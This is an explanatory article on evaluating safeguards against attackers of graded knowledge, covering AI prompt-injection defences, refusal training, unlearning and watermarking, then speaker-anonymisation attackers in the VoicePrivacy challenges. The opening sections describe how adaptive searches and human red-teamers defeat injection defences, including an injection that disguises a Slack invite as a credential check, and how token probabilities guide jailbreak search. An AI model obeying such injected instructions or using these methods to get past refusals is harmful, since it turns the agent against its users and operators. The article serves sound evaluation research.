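# Graded attacker knowledge in the evaluation of AI safety mitigations

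## Threat models and the three safeguards in question

Graded attacker evaluation tests a protective measure against a series of attackers, each of whom knows more, or can do more, than the one before. Researchers who disguise recorded voices to hide the speaker's identity already work this way. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, remove dangerous knowledge from it or watermark its output. They have to find out whether the safeguard still works when somebody tries to get round it, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker knows and can do.

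Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, in the hope that the agent follows them. Two defences against it are Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded on as few as 1% of the attacked tasks. The researchers then used a search program that tries hidden instructions, scores the results, keeps the most promising candidates and has a language model vary them. This raised the success rate above 95% against both defences.

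One successful injection presented the attacker's goal, inviting a stranger into a company's Slack workspace, as a credential check that had to come before the user's task. Repeating the user's task, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't stop this injection, because the injected text never competes with that task. Human attackers also succeeded, 265 times against Spotlighting and 178 times against Prompt Sandwiching. Training a model to resist injections did not help much either. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model with such training, rose from a reported 2% to 96% under the same kind of search, and most of the twelve defences in the study fared about as badly. The low figures were correct, but only for an attacker who tries a list of old attacks and then stops.

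### Mitigations, success rates and the parts of a threat model

A mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI system or to stop the system from leaking something. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, reserves the term for measures against severe harms, especially to national security and public safety. A watermark hardly fits that narrower definition because it only makes AI output recognisable afterwards, but someone who wants to remove it is still an attacker.

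Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that get past a defence. These two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt on a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts on each task gets through at least once on about 95% of tasks, even though the defence stops 99% of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer.

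A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list goals, knowledge and capabilities; it helps to split capabilities into access and resources, which makes four parts. Imagine someone attacking a chatbot that refuses to write malware:

- Their goal is working code that steals passwords. (An attacker who only wants an embarrassing screenshot has a much easier job.)
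- Their knowledge is that a second model screens every answer before it appears.
- Their access is an ordinary paid account, through which they send text and read replies.
- Their resources are a free weekend and $200.

Limited resources alone can rule out an attack. GCG, a well-known automated attack, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

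Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, a claim of security is either impossible or trivial to falsify. A developer could dismiss every successful attack as outside what they meant, and a critic could always imagine an attacker who rewrites the model's weights. A written threat model prevents both. If a developer claims that a classifier withstands alterations up to a certain size, a critic who fools it with a larger one has not disproved the claim, though they may have shown that the promised protection is of little use.

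In research on images that fool classifiers, the threat model even enters the formula for robustness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, x an ordinary image with correct label y, and x′ the altered image. D measures how far the two images differ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the most damaging x′ within distance ε, and the expectation averages over images. The condition under the maximum defines the attacker's capability. Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, can take almost any wording and length, so they have no equally natural ε. The limits on the attacker therefore usually have to be described in prose. In either case, testers can rarely compute the maximum. They try the attacks they can think of, and the worst damage they find is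 a lower bound on the worst possible.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the defence. It usually comes from a published list of prompts that once worked on an older model. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test.

Much testing falls in between. A researcher may run an automated attack such as GCG, which tunes its text against the defended model, but with settings and an objective that someone else chose for other targets. Carlini and colleagues consider this insufficient, however good the attack, and Nasr and colleagues make the same criticism of work on language models. Gradient masking is the classic reason such a test misleads. An optimiser uses gradients to determine how to change its input, and a defence can distort them so that the optimiser fails to find harmful inputs that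 still exist. An attacker who knows about the distortion can estimate usable gradients by querying the model, or optimise a different objective.

Papers also differ in how they define static and adaptive attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes them by the attacker's knowledge. The static attacker knows the names of the agent's tools but not the defence, while the adaptive attacker knows the defence and writes around it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, and an attack is static if its author writes it beforehand and never queries the target. Someone who reads about a defence, writes one email to get around it and sends it without first querying the target is therefore adaptive by the first definition and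 static by the second. It seems better to call the email adaptive, since its author shaped it to the defence, but anyone who reads "robust to static attacks" has to check which definition the paper uses.

### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can see the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and internal states, and can compute gradients directly. Definitions of these terms also vary. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define white-box and black-box attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, including its training data. They place a range of "gray-box" attacks between the two, such as attacks by someone who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

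In an intermediate case, an interface returns token probabilities along with the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it emits one. Suppose that an attacker's prompt draws a refusal. The text shows only that the prompt failed, but the probabilities might show that a small change of wording raised the chance of a reply beginning with "Sure" from 0.1% to 0.4%. The attacker then knows to keep the change and try another, even though the visible answer is still a refusal. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat black-box access with output scores and black-box access to text only as different settings.

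A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box attackers, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but one that withstands black-box attackers may fail against white-box ones. The developer partly chooses which setting applies. It can withhold both weights and probabilities by running the model behind an interface, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access and a copy they can retrain.

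### Refusal training, unlearning and watermarking

Refusal training is meant to change a model's behaviour so that it declines harmful requests. The first stage of training gives the model broad abilities but no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add further stages. They fine-tune the model (train it a little more) on examples of good refusals and of helpful, harmless answers. They also have people, or another AI system following a written set of principles, judge which of two answers is better, and they reward the model for producing the preferred kind. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current methods leave the underlying capabilities in place, so a jailbreak could still give a user access to them.

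Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. Ideally, it would produce the same model as training from scratch without the offending data. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, note that this comparison is usually impractical for large language models, because retraining costs too much and outsiders often cannot get the training data. Developers settle for an approximation, such as further training that overwrites the knowledge, and check it with two sets of questions. The model should now do badly on the forget set but as well as before on the retain set. In WMDP, one of the most popular benchmarks, the forget set consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the retain set is drawn from college-level questions in neighbouring subjects. The implied claim is stronger than the one for refusal training, since a model without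 the knowledge could not give the dangerous answer however it was asked. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore the capability.

Watermarking marks a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later, without changing the model's abilities. A language model normally picks each next word at random from several likely candidates. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only the source of that randomness, so the text reads normally but someone with the right key can estimate how likely it is that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote part of it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text mark "may persist through some editing" but may fail after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, or in very short passages. Image marks are placed in the pixels, and Google DeepMind has described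 its own as detectable after cropping, filters, colour changes and lossy compression. These are mostly changes that pictures undergo in ordinary use, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, warns against presenting evidence about random corruption as evidence about an adaptive adversary.

### Who relies on the claims

Developers rely on such claims when they decide whether to release a model. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, a company first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the company applies mitigations, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Overestimating a safeguard makes that risk look smaller than it is. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers start by writing down what their safeguards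 must prevent, and describes naming the threat actors and assumptions as useful too. It accepts as evidence both static tests on existing datasets and red-teaming, in which people actively try to break the safeguard, though the two can be evidence about very different attackers.

Regulators rely on them too, most visibly for watermarks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how providers can meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to mark AI-generated content by means that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before August. The law firm Freshfields reads the final code as requiring at least two layers of marking in practice. This suggests that the drafters did not expect any single mark to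 be enough, though a mark's robustness still depends on what someone does to it.

Other people want to find out where a picture came from. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* offers a detector that anyone can use, covering images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI. Journalists use these tools, and the broadcasters' organisation EBU cautions them that heavy compression or tampering could hamper detection. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the company's own checking tool gives no definite result if it finds no mark. An open detector also lets a person who is trying to remove a mark check whether they have succeeded.

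When someone reports that a safeguard works, all of these people need to know which attackers it was tested against. Thaker and colleagues observe that most papers on unlearning do not state a threat model. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, shows that a threat model can be stated in a few lines. It distinguishes an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows that some such defence is active but not which rule it applies, and one who knows the rule and can optimise against it. The experiments replay fixed attacks, so they directly test only the first attacker, and the paper disclaims robustness against the third. The second attacker, who suspects a defence and probes for it, is not directly tested, but may well be the one a deployed product meets most often.

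## The graded attackers of speaker anonymisation

The three attackers in *AlcaTRAz* have close counterparts in research on speaker anonymisation, where researchers usually also build each attacker and run it against the defence.

Suppose someone wants to share speech recordings, perhaps with a company that collects them to improve its voice assistant, without revealing who is talking. They first pass each recording through an anonymiser, software that keeps the words but replaces the voice. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues organised the first round of VoicePrivacy, a recurring competition for anonymisers. In *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), they describe anonymisation as a game between users and attackers. The user publishes speech that sounds as if somebody else, a "pseudo-speaker", had said it. The attacker has a few recordings of a known person and tries to work out which published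 utterances are that person's. Researchers call the published recordings trial utterances and the attacker's reference recordings enrolment utterances.

The competition tests only how the voice is anonymised, so a speaker who says her name in a recording still identifies herself.

### From a recording to a guess

Suppose the attacker has three voicemail messages from a woman called Anna and a public database of anonymised speech. The attacker uses a speaker recogniser, a program that estimates whether two recordings come from the same person.

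First, the recogniser turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. Engineers train a neural network to tell hundreds or thousands of speakers apart, then use the values from one of its last hidden layers as the embedding. In the x-vector design, which most of the experiments below use, an embedding usually has 512 numbers. Two recordings of one person should have similar embeddings even if the words differ.

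The attacker then compares Anna's embedding with that of each published utterance. The simplest score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A more elaborate method, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), also models how much embeddings vary between recordings of one person and how much they vary between people. Its score is a likelihood ratio:

$$s(x_A, x_T) = \frac{p(x_A, x_T \mid \text{same speaker})}{p(x_A, x_T \mid \text{different speakers})}$$

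Here x_A is Anna's embedding and x_T is the embedding of the published utterance. In practice researchers use the logarithm, so a positive score favours "same speaker" and a negative score favours "different speakers".

Finally, the attacker picks a threshold. Any utterance that scores above it counts as Anna's.

### Equal error rate

This attacker can miss an utterance that really is Anna's, or match her to one that is somebody else's. Raising the threshold causes more misses and fewer false matches. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the two are equally frequent:

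$$\text{EER} = P_{\text{miss}}(\theta_{\text{EER}}) = P_{\text{fa}}(\theta_{\text{EER}})$$

A hypothetical test has 100 same-speaker pairs and 1,000 different-speaker pairs. At a threshold of 0, the attacker misses 5 of the 100 (5%) and falsely matches 300 of the 1,000 (30%). At a threshold of 10, it misses 40 (40%) and falsely matches 40 (4%). At a threshold of 4, it misses 15 and falsely matches 150. Both rates are then 15%, so the EER is 15%.

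A higher EER means better privacy for the user. At 0%, the attacker separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, and at 50% the attacker does no better than chance. The EER is not the share of people whom an attacker would identify. Suppose the EER is 5% and a database holds 10,000 utterances, 50 of them Anna's. At the EER threshold, the attacker finds about 48 of hers and wrongly flags about 500 others, so fewer than one in ten flagged utterances is Anna's. This is still a serious loss of privacy, because the attacker has about 550 candidates instead of 10,000 and can use what the speakers say to narrow them further.

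*Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports EERs of 47 to 58% for one anonymiser when the attacker compares its output with original recordings. Part of the excess over 50% may be chance, but a true EER of 58% would protect speakers no better than one of 50%. It would mean that Anna's altered speech tends to resemble Anna less than a stranger's altered speech does. An attacker who notices this can reverse the rule and count low scores as matches, which cuts the error rate from 58% to 42%. An attacker who has the anonymiser can notice it by testing the rule on speakers they know. An EER of 50% therefore represents the best possible privacy protection. *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization* (Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of the measure that cannot exceed 50%.

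Even an EER of exactly 50% can be misleading. *Anonymizing Speech* (Champion, 2023), a doctoral thesis, simulates a case in which the different-speaker scores form two humps, one low and one high, with the same-speaker scores in the gap between them. No single threshold separates the groups, so the EER is 50%. An attacker who accepts only middling scores does much better, and recalibrating the scores to reflect this lowers the EER to 15%. Such distributions are unlikely with ordinary speech, but odd and overlapping ones are common after anonymisation. Partly for such reasons, *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the EER, which most published results still use, with measures derived from European legal definitions of anonymity.

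### Four attackers

All four standard attackers follow the procedure above. They differ in how they prepare the reference recordings and the recogniser.

| Attacker | Reference recordings | Recogniser trained on | Knows the user's pseudo-speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Ordinary speech | No, and does not know that the speech was altered |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised with the same system | Ordinary speech | No |
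| Semi-informed | Anonymised with the same system | Anonymised speech | No |
| Informed | Anonymised with the same system and the same choices | Anonymised speech, with the same choices | Yes |

The ignorant attacker compares Anna's real voice with altered voices, which is a poor comparison because the anonymiser has changed only one side. The lazy-informed attacker removes this mismatch by running the voicemail messages through the same anonymiser, which is easy if the software is public. Tomashenko and colleagues mention that the attacker could also remove the mismatch by finding some anonymised speech online and inferring from its content who is talking.

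A recogniser trained on ordinary speech learns the differences between ordinary voices, which the anonymiser tries to overwrite. It may disregard the details in which any trace of Anna's voice remains. The semi-informed attacker therefore anonymises a public collection of labelled speech and retrains the recogniser on it. Champion describes this as teaching the recogniser to undo the anonymisation, at least to some extent. The VoicePrivacy version uses about 104,000 utterances by 921 people from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings.

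The lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers differ in effort, not in what they know, although their names suggest different levels of information. *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021) states explicitly that the only difference between them is the data used to train the recogniser.

An informed attacker also knows the random choices the anonymiser made. If the anonymiser turned Anna into pseudo-speaker 17, the attacker does the same to the voicemail messages.

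### One label, several attackers

These definitions are now fairly stable within the VoicePrivacy community. According to *Listen to the Features* (2026), the 2026 challenge still scores entries against a semi-informed attacker who has the anonymiser and retrains the recogniser. Outside that community, the same terms can have different meanings.

V-Cloak is an anonymiser that adds small disturbances to a recording so that a recogniser fails but human listeners still hear the speaker's own voice. *V-CLOAK* (Deng, Teng and colleagues, 2022) calls an attacker semi-informed if they know that the speech had been altered but not which anonymiser was used. This attacker keeps the original reference recordings and tries to clean the published ones with standard filters and compression. MP3 compression worked best, lowering the average EER by about nine points to 36.84%. A semi-informed attacker in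 VoicePrivacy has the anonymiser itself and would not need to guess at a filter.

V-Cloak's "informed" attacker has the anonymiser and passes the reference recordings through it, but uses an existing recogniser without retraining it. This is roughly the lazy-informed attacker of VoicePrivacy. Against it, V-Cloak reached an average EER of 42.57% in its best configuration, and 36.47% when the attacker also knew the target voice. These figures would be impressive against an attacker who was informed in Champion's sense, but are much less so against this one. Champion objects that the evaluation lacks an attacker who trains a recogniser on V-Cloak's output, and Deng and colleagues leave such training to future work. The omission matters more than usual because V-Cloak works by misleading recognisers and leaves the voice audibly intact.

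Smaller differences are common too. The 2020 paper on design choices calls its strongest attacker "semi-ignorant", though other papers call this kind of attacker lazy-informed. In *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient* (2020), an attacker counts as semi-informed if they have the anonymiser but not its settings, whether or not they retrain anything. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) gives its attacker anonymised reference recordings but no access to the anonymiser. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) describes the semi-informed attacker as the worst case, although the informed attacker is stronger by definition.

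Even papers that define the attacker tiers in the same way may vary something else along with the tier. In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026), the ignorant attacker uses a ready-made recogniser from one toolkit, while the semi-informed attacker trains a recogniser of a different design on anonymised speech. A gap between their results could be partly due to the design as well as the training.

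### The 2019 experiment

The practice of grading attackers goes back largely to *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers* (2019). Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues observed that earlier studies had all assumed an attacker who did not know the speech had been altered. Protection tested only against such an attacker may depend entirely on keeping the method secret, which the security community has long rejected as "security by obscurity". A method that runs on users' phones is also hard to keep secret, because anyone can inspect the code.

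They tested three ways of converting one voice into another. The first, VoiceMask, stretches or squeezes a voice's frequencies by a random amount that stays fixed for the whole utterance. The second, based on vocal tract length normalisation, sorts the sounds of speech into eight classes and warps each one separately towards a target speaker. The third is a neural network that tries to encode what someone says separately from who is saying it, then combines the original content with the target's voice.

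They also varied how the anonymiser picks the target voice. It could use one target for everybody, draw a target once for each speaker, or draw a new one for every utterance. In the last two cases, it drew from a pool of 100 targets.

The test set contained 29 LibriSpeech readers (13 men and 16 women), with 438 reference utterances and 1,496 published ones. To train their recognisers, the attackers had 460 hours of other people's speech. On unaltered recordings, the x-vector recogniser had an EER of 4.31%. After conversion by the disentanglement method, the results were:

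| Attacker | One target for everyone | One target per speaker | New target per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 27.68% | 32.20% | 30.59% |
| Semi-informed | 13.64% | 43.03% | 5.42% |
| Informed | 4.71% | 0.20% | 5.52% |

If Srivastava and colleagues had tested only the ignorant attacker, the three options would have looked similar, with per-speaker targets slightly ahead. Against the semi-informed attacker, per-speaker targets look excellent and per-utterance targets look nearly worthless. But an informed attacker identifies speakers more reliably from recordings anonymised with per-speaker targets than from the original recordings.

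A target voice can itself identify the speaker. Suppose all of Anna's published speech has been converted to target voice 17, which hardly anyone else in the test has. The informed attacker converts her voicemail messages to the same voice and can then easily match them to the published speech. This would work even if the conversion had removed every trace of Anna's real voice.

The semi-informed attacker has to draw a target at random, say number 62, so Anna's reference recordings sound like one person and her published speech like another. The recogniser's training probably made things worse. Each speaker in the attacker's training data also kept a single target, so the recogniser could tell the speakers apart just by telling the targets apart. It will therefore classify speech with targets 17 and 62 as coming from different people, which is why this attacker did worse than the ignorant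 one.

With a new target for every utterance, the target voice is useless as a clue during training. The recogniser can succeed only by picking up what remains of the original speaker, and evidently a great deal remains, since 5.42% is close to the 4.31% on unaltered speech. Knowing the exact targets adds nothing. (With 29 speakers, the difference between 5.42% and 5.52% means nothing either.)

Vocal tract length normalisation showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The semi-informed attacker had an EER of 23.37% with per-speaker targets and 6.32% with per-utterance targets. VoiceMask was tested only with new random settings for each utterance, and its EER fell from 28.69% against the ignorant attacker to 5.01% against the informed one.

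Srivastava and colleagues concluded that per-speaker targets protect privacy quite effectively against the semi-informed attacker, whom they considered more realistic. Later evidence makes that conclusion doubtful. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022), a semi-informed attacker does better by training on speech with a new target for every utterance, even when each user keeps a single target. The 2019 attacker could have done this without knowing anything more, so the 43.03% may partly reflect a poor choice of training data.

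Their other conclusion, that anonymisation can protect identity completely against an ignorant attacker, depends on the recogniser. With i-vectors, an older kind of embedding, the ignorant attacker's EER for per-utterance targets was 49.85%, which is almost chance level. It fell to 30.59% when x-vectors were used on the same speech.

The anonymiser failed even though it altered the speech heavily. Disentanglement with per-utterance targets raised a speech-to-text system's word error rate from 9.4% to 115.1%. The rate can exceed 100% because the system may insert words that nobody said. The converted speech was useless for automatic transcription, yet a semi-informed attacker could still recognise the speakers almost as well as before.

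### Champion's case for the informed attacker

Few people expect to face an informed attacker in practice. Such an attacker would have to know which target voice the anonymiser drew for each recording, and the user's device has no reason to disclose that. The 2019 paper called this attacker not very realistic, and the 2020 paper on design choices left it out for that reason. Champion agrees that informed attackers may be unrealistic but wants to test against them anyway.

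A semi-informed attacker may have a high error rate because the anonymiser removed the speaker's voice or because the attacker's recogniser was badly suited to the job. A designer who wants to improve the anonymiser needs to know which. An attacker who knows every choice can train a recogniser for exactly the speech under test, so a rise in the EER is then much more likely to come from better anonymisation. Champion borrows this reasoning from software testing, where white-box tests find the most faults.

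The thesis illustrates the problem with the "dense" method of choosing targets, which averages voices from a crowded region of the embedding space. A semi-informed attacker who trained on speech anonymised in the same way had an EER of 39.2% against it, which looks like strong protection. Champion then retrained the recogniser on speech whose targets were chosen at random and attacked the same published recordings again. The EER fell to 20.9%, so much of the apparent protection had come from using poor training data for the recogniser.

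In *Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment*, Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2021) tested an informed attacker without assuming that the attacker had stolen the user's random choices. They removed those choices by converting every speaker to the same target voice, so anyone with the anonymiser and its settings also knew the target. They repeated the experiment with 40 targets, 20 female and 20 male, spread as widely as possible over the range of voices, and trained a new recogniser for each.

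The researchers expected good anonymisation because every speaker now sounded like the same person. The average EER was 11.6% for women and 10.6% for men, up from 7.66% and 1.11% on the original recordings. None of the 40 targets was clearly better than the others. About half the speakers were as easy to link to their real identity as before, whichever target the researchers used, and the improvement in the averages came from the other half.

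Tomashenko and colleagues object that giving the attacker the same pseudo-speakers as the user is of little practical interest. They point out that such attackers identify people as well as if the speech had not been anonymised. This objection seems right for per-speaker targets. The 0.20% in the 2019 experiment mostly reflects how distinctive the target voices were, rather than how much of the original voices remained. Champion similarly advises against per-speaker targets in privacy tests and recommends either one target for everyone or a random one for each utterance.

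That advice works better in a laboratory than in some products. Listeners to an anonymised meeting have to be able to tell the participants apart, which is why the 2020 challenge required one pseudo-speaker per person. The informed attacker is also more plausible here. If Anna says her name once during the meeting, the attacker has a labelled sample of her pseudo-voice and can pick out everything else she said there. Tomashenko and colleagues want users to take a new random pseudo-speaker for each conversation, so that the attacker couldn't use this sample to identify her in other meetings.

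Champion also concedes that the semi-informed attacker measured the strength of the anonymisation as well as the informed one did when the anonymiser's targets were sensibly chosen and the recogniser was well trained. In these experiments, the informed attacker's advantage was that the training never went wrong.

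## What stronger attackers did to voice anonymisation scores

The VoicePrivacy Challenges began in 2020 with three of these attackers and later kept only the semi-informed one. Each time researchers improved that attacker, the measured protection fell, and the ranking of the anonymisers often changed.

### The 2020 challenge

Seven teams entered 16 anonymisers in the first challenge, and the organisers added two baselines. Most entries replaced the speaker's x-vector with an artificial one and resynthesised the speech. A few used simpler signal processing to shift the frequencies of the voice.

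On the original recordings, the organisers' recogniser had an EER of 3.29%. Against the ignorant attacker, the anonymisers scored between 22.56% and 53.37%. Several, including the main baseline, B1, exceeded 50%. Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that these systems fully met the anonymisation requirement against this attacker.

The organisers then anonymised the reference recordings too, as a lazy-informed attacker would, and every EER fell. The best results were now between 33% and 43%, and the best average over all the test sets was 37.79%. When the organisers also retrained the recogniser on anonymised speech, the best results fell to between 16% and 26%. This test covered only the two baselines and four entries, because only four teams had submitted anonymised training speech. The other twelve systems were not tested this way and may have done better or worse.

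The stronger attacker also changed which systems clearly beat B1. Five (A1, A2, M1, M1c1 and K2) did so against the ignorant attacker, and four others (S2, S2c1, O1 and O1c1) did so against the lazy-informed one. B1 creates each new voice by averaging 100 real ones, which makes its voices unnaturally alike. The Oxford team behind O1 and O1c1 thought this similarity would help someone trying to reverse the process, so they generated voices that differed from each other about as much as real ones do.

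K2, an entry from Kyoto, came third against the ignorant attacker, but its EER against the lazy-informed attacker was only 3.75%, so it protected speakers hardly better than publishing the original recordings. Its output was acoustically very different from ordinary speech, which is enough to defeat an attacker who compares it with original recordings. However, K2 took its replacement voices from the few dozen test speakers, whereas B1 used a separate collection of more than a thousand people. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, this left only a few speakers whom a recogniser would confuse with each other. If an attacker runs Anna's voicemail messages through K2, the messages pick up the same distortion as her published speech and evidently still resemble it more than other people's.

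Human listeners did not notice the problem. The organisers asked 47 native English speakers to compare altered recordings with the originals, which put them in the same position as the ignorant attacker. K2 was among the three systems that hid speakers best from these listeners, but it also sounded the least natural. The organisers point out that a recording may seem to come from somebody else just because it is badly distorted.

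### One attacker and four thresholds

In 2022 and 2024 the organisers tested entries only against the semi-informed attacker. Writing about the 2024 edition, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain that this attacker was conceptually the strongest attack model known. Champion considers it the most realistic, because users need a public anonymiser and attackers can get it too.

Ranking entries by EER alone would let a system that outputs silence win, so the organisers set minimum EERs, which in 2024 were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An entry that clears a threshold competes in that category, where the organisers rank it by how accurately software can transcribe the altered speech and, separately, by how well another program can recognise the speaker's emotion.

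Two of the 2024 entries show how this works. T8-1 transcribed each recording and had a synthetic voice read out the text. Its EER was 49.5%, but the emotion program picked the right one of four emotions only 30.6% of the time on average, and guessing would give 25%. T10-2 used a neural audio codec, a network that compresses speech into a sequence of codes. Its EER was only 40.4%, but it scored 60.8% on emotion and its speech was slightly easier to transcribe. Both EERs were above the 40% threshold, so T8-1's extra nine points of privacy didn't count towards its ranking, and T10-2 ranked higher on both emotion and transcription.

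This gives teams a reason to aim just above a threshold. T10's designers could trade privacy against quality by changing one weight. At 0.9 the system landed in the 30% category, and at 0.8 it reached the 40% category by only 0.4 points. A slightly better attacker could move it back down to the 30% category.

The attack also depended on the teams being tested, because each team anonymised the speech used to train the attacker's recogniser. The rules required teams to anonymise this speech exactly as they did the test speech, but T10's training spech did not fully comply. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the attack and made T10's system look more private than it was.

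An average can also hide large differences between people. Another 2024 entry, T17, had an EER of 27% overall, but 34% for women and 20% for men. In *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure*, Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) object to the EER more generally because it pools everyone's scores, although an attacker may be looking for one speaker among many.

### The Attacker Challenge

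The organisers next held a competition for attackers. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), they acknowledge that the earlier challenges often assumed fixed attacks, while real attackers can use any clue they find. They chose seven anonymisers as targets: three baselines (B3, B4 and B5) and four entries from 2024 (T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1).

Participants received the altered test recordings, the reference recordings, and the training speech in both original and altered form. They also had a description of each anonymiser and, for the three baselines, the code. Of the 41 teams that registered, 11 submitted results. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25–44% of its previous value. It concludes that the 2024 results had overestimated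 the protection. The best anonymisers still had EERs above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection.

The attackers were still semi-informed, but their methods were stronger. The team that won against six of the seven anonymisers took a recogniser that already worked well on ordinary speech and adapted it to anonymised speech by training a small set of extra weights. A different team won against T8-5, which randomly chooses, for each utterance, whether to convert the voice or have a synthetic voice read a transcript. *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024) describes their method, which lowered T8-5's EER by nearly 15 points.

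Tomashenko and colleagues define the privacy of an anonymiser as the lowest error rate among all attackers. Call the lowest error rate among the attacks tried so far the measured protection. True protection is the lowest error rate that any attacker with the same knowledge and means could achieve. Apart from sampling error, the measured figure can only be too high:

$$\min_{a \,\in\, \text{attacks tried}} \text{EER}(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \,\in\, \text{attacks possible}} \text{EER}(a)$$

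The Attacker Challenge narrowed the gap, but nobody could tell how much of it remained.

### An attacker trained on other voice converters

Most attackers in the challenge were trained on the output of one anonymiser at a time. Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DAST*, noticed that anonymisers work much like voice converters, which make one person sound like another. They therefore used an existing large collection of converted speech to train an attacker in advance.

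They first trained a recogniser on ordinary speech from 5,944 people. They then trained it to identify the original speakers in about 9,000 hours of speech from eight voice converters, none of which was among the seven anonymisers. This required it to use cues that survived eight kinds of distortion. Finally, they fine-tuned it on speech from the anonymiser under attack. The table gives the EER after the second and third steps, alongside the results of two earlier attackers.

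| Anonymiser | Official 2024 attacker | Top attacker in the challenge | DAST before fine-tuning | DAST after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 13.8% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 25.5% | 27.3% | 19.2% |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | 26.4% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| T10-2 | 40.4% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 27.8% | 29.9% | 20.8% |

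Before fine-tuning, the recogniser had not been trained on speech from any of these anonymisers, yet it beat the top challenge attacker on B4 and T10-2 and came within about four points of it on the rest. It also did better than the official semi-informed attacker against every system. It is hard to place in the usual tiers. Like a lazy-informed attacker, it compares anonymised recordings without having been trained on the anonymiser's output, but unlike a lazy-informed attacker, it was trained on more than ordinary speech.

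Fine-tuning does not take much data. With a tenth of the training speech, roughly 10,000 utterances, the attacker beat the earlier ones on six of the seven anonymisers. Arefeen and colleagues also released the model from the second step, so others can attack a new anonymiser without repeating the resource-intensive part. The converted speech and the test speech both came from LibriSpeech, though from different readers, so the attacker may do less well on phone calls or meetings.

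The ranking changed again. T10-2, which had the best trade-off in the top category in 2024, became the easiest of the seven to attack. Under the 2024 thresholds, it would have dropped from the 40% category to below the 10% minimum. T8-5 was now the best protected, perhaps because it passes some utterances through a transcript that keeps little except the words. But small differences in these rankings are not reliable. When other researchers ran the official attacker on T12-5, they got 33.2%, nearly ten points below the figure in the table.

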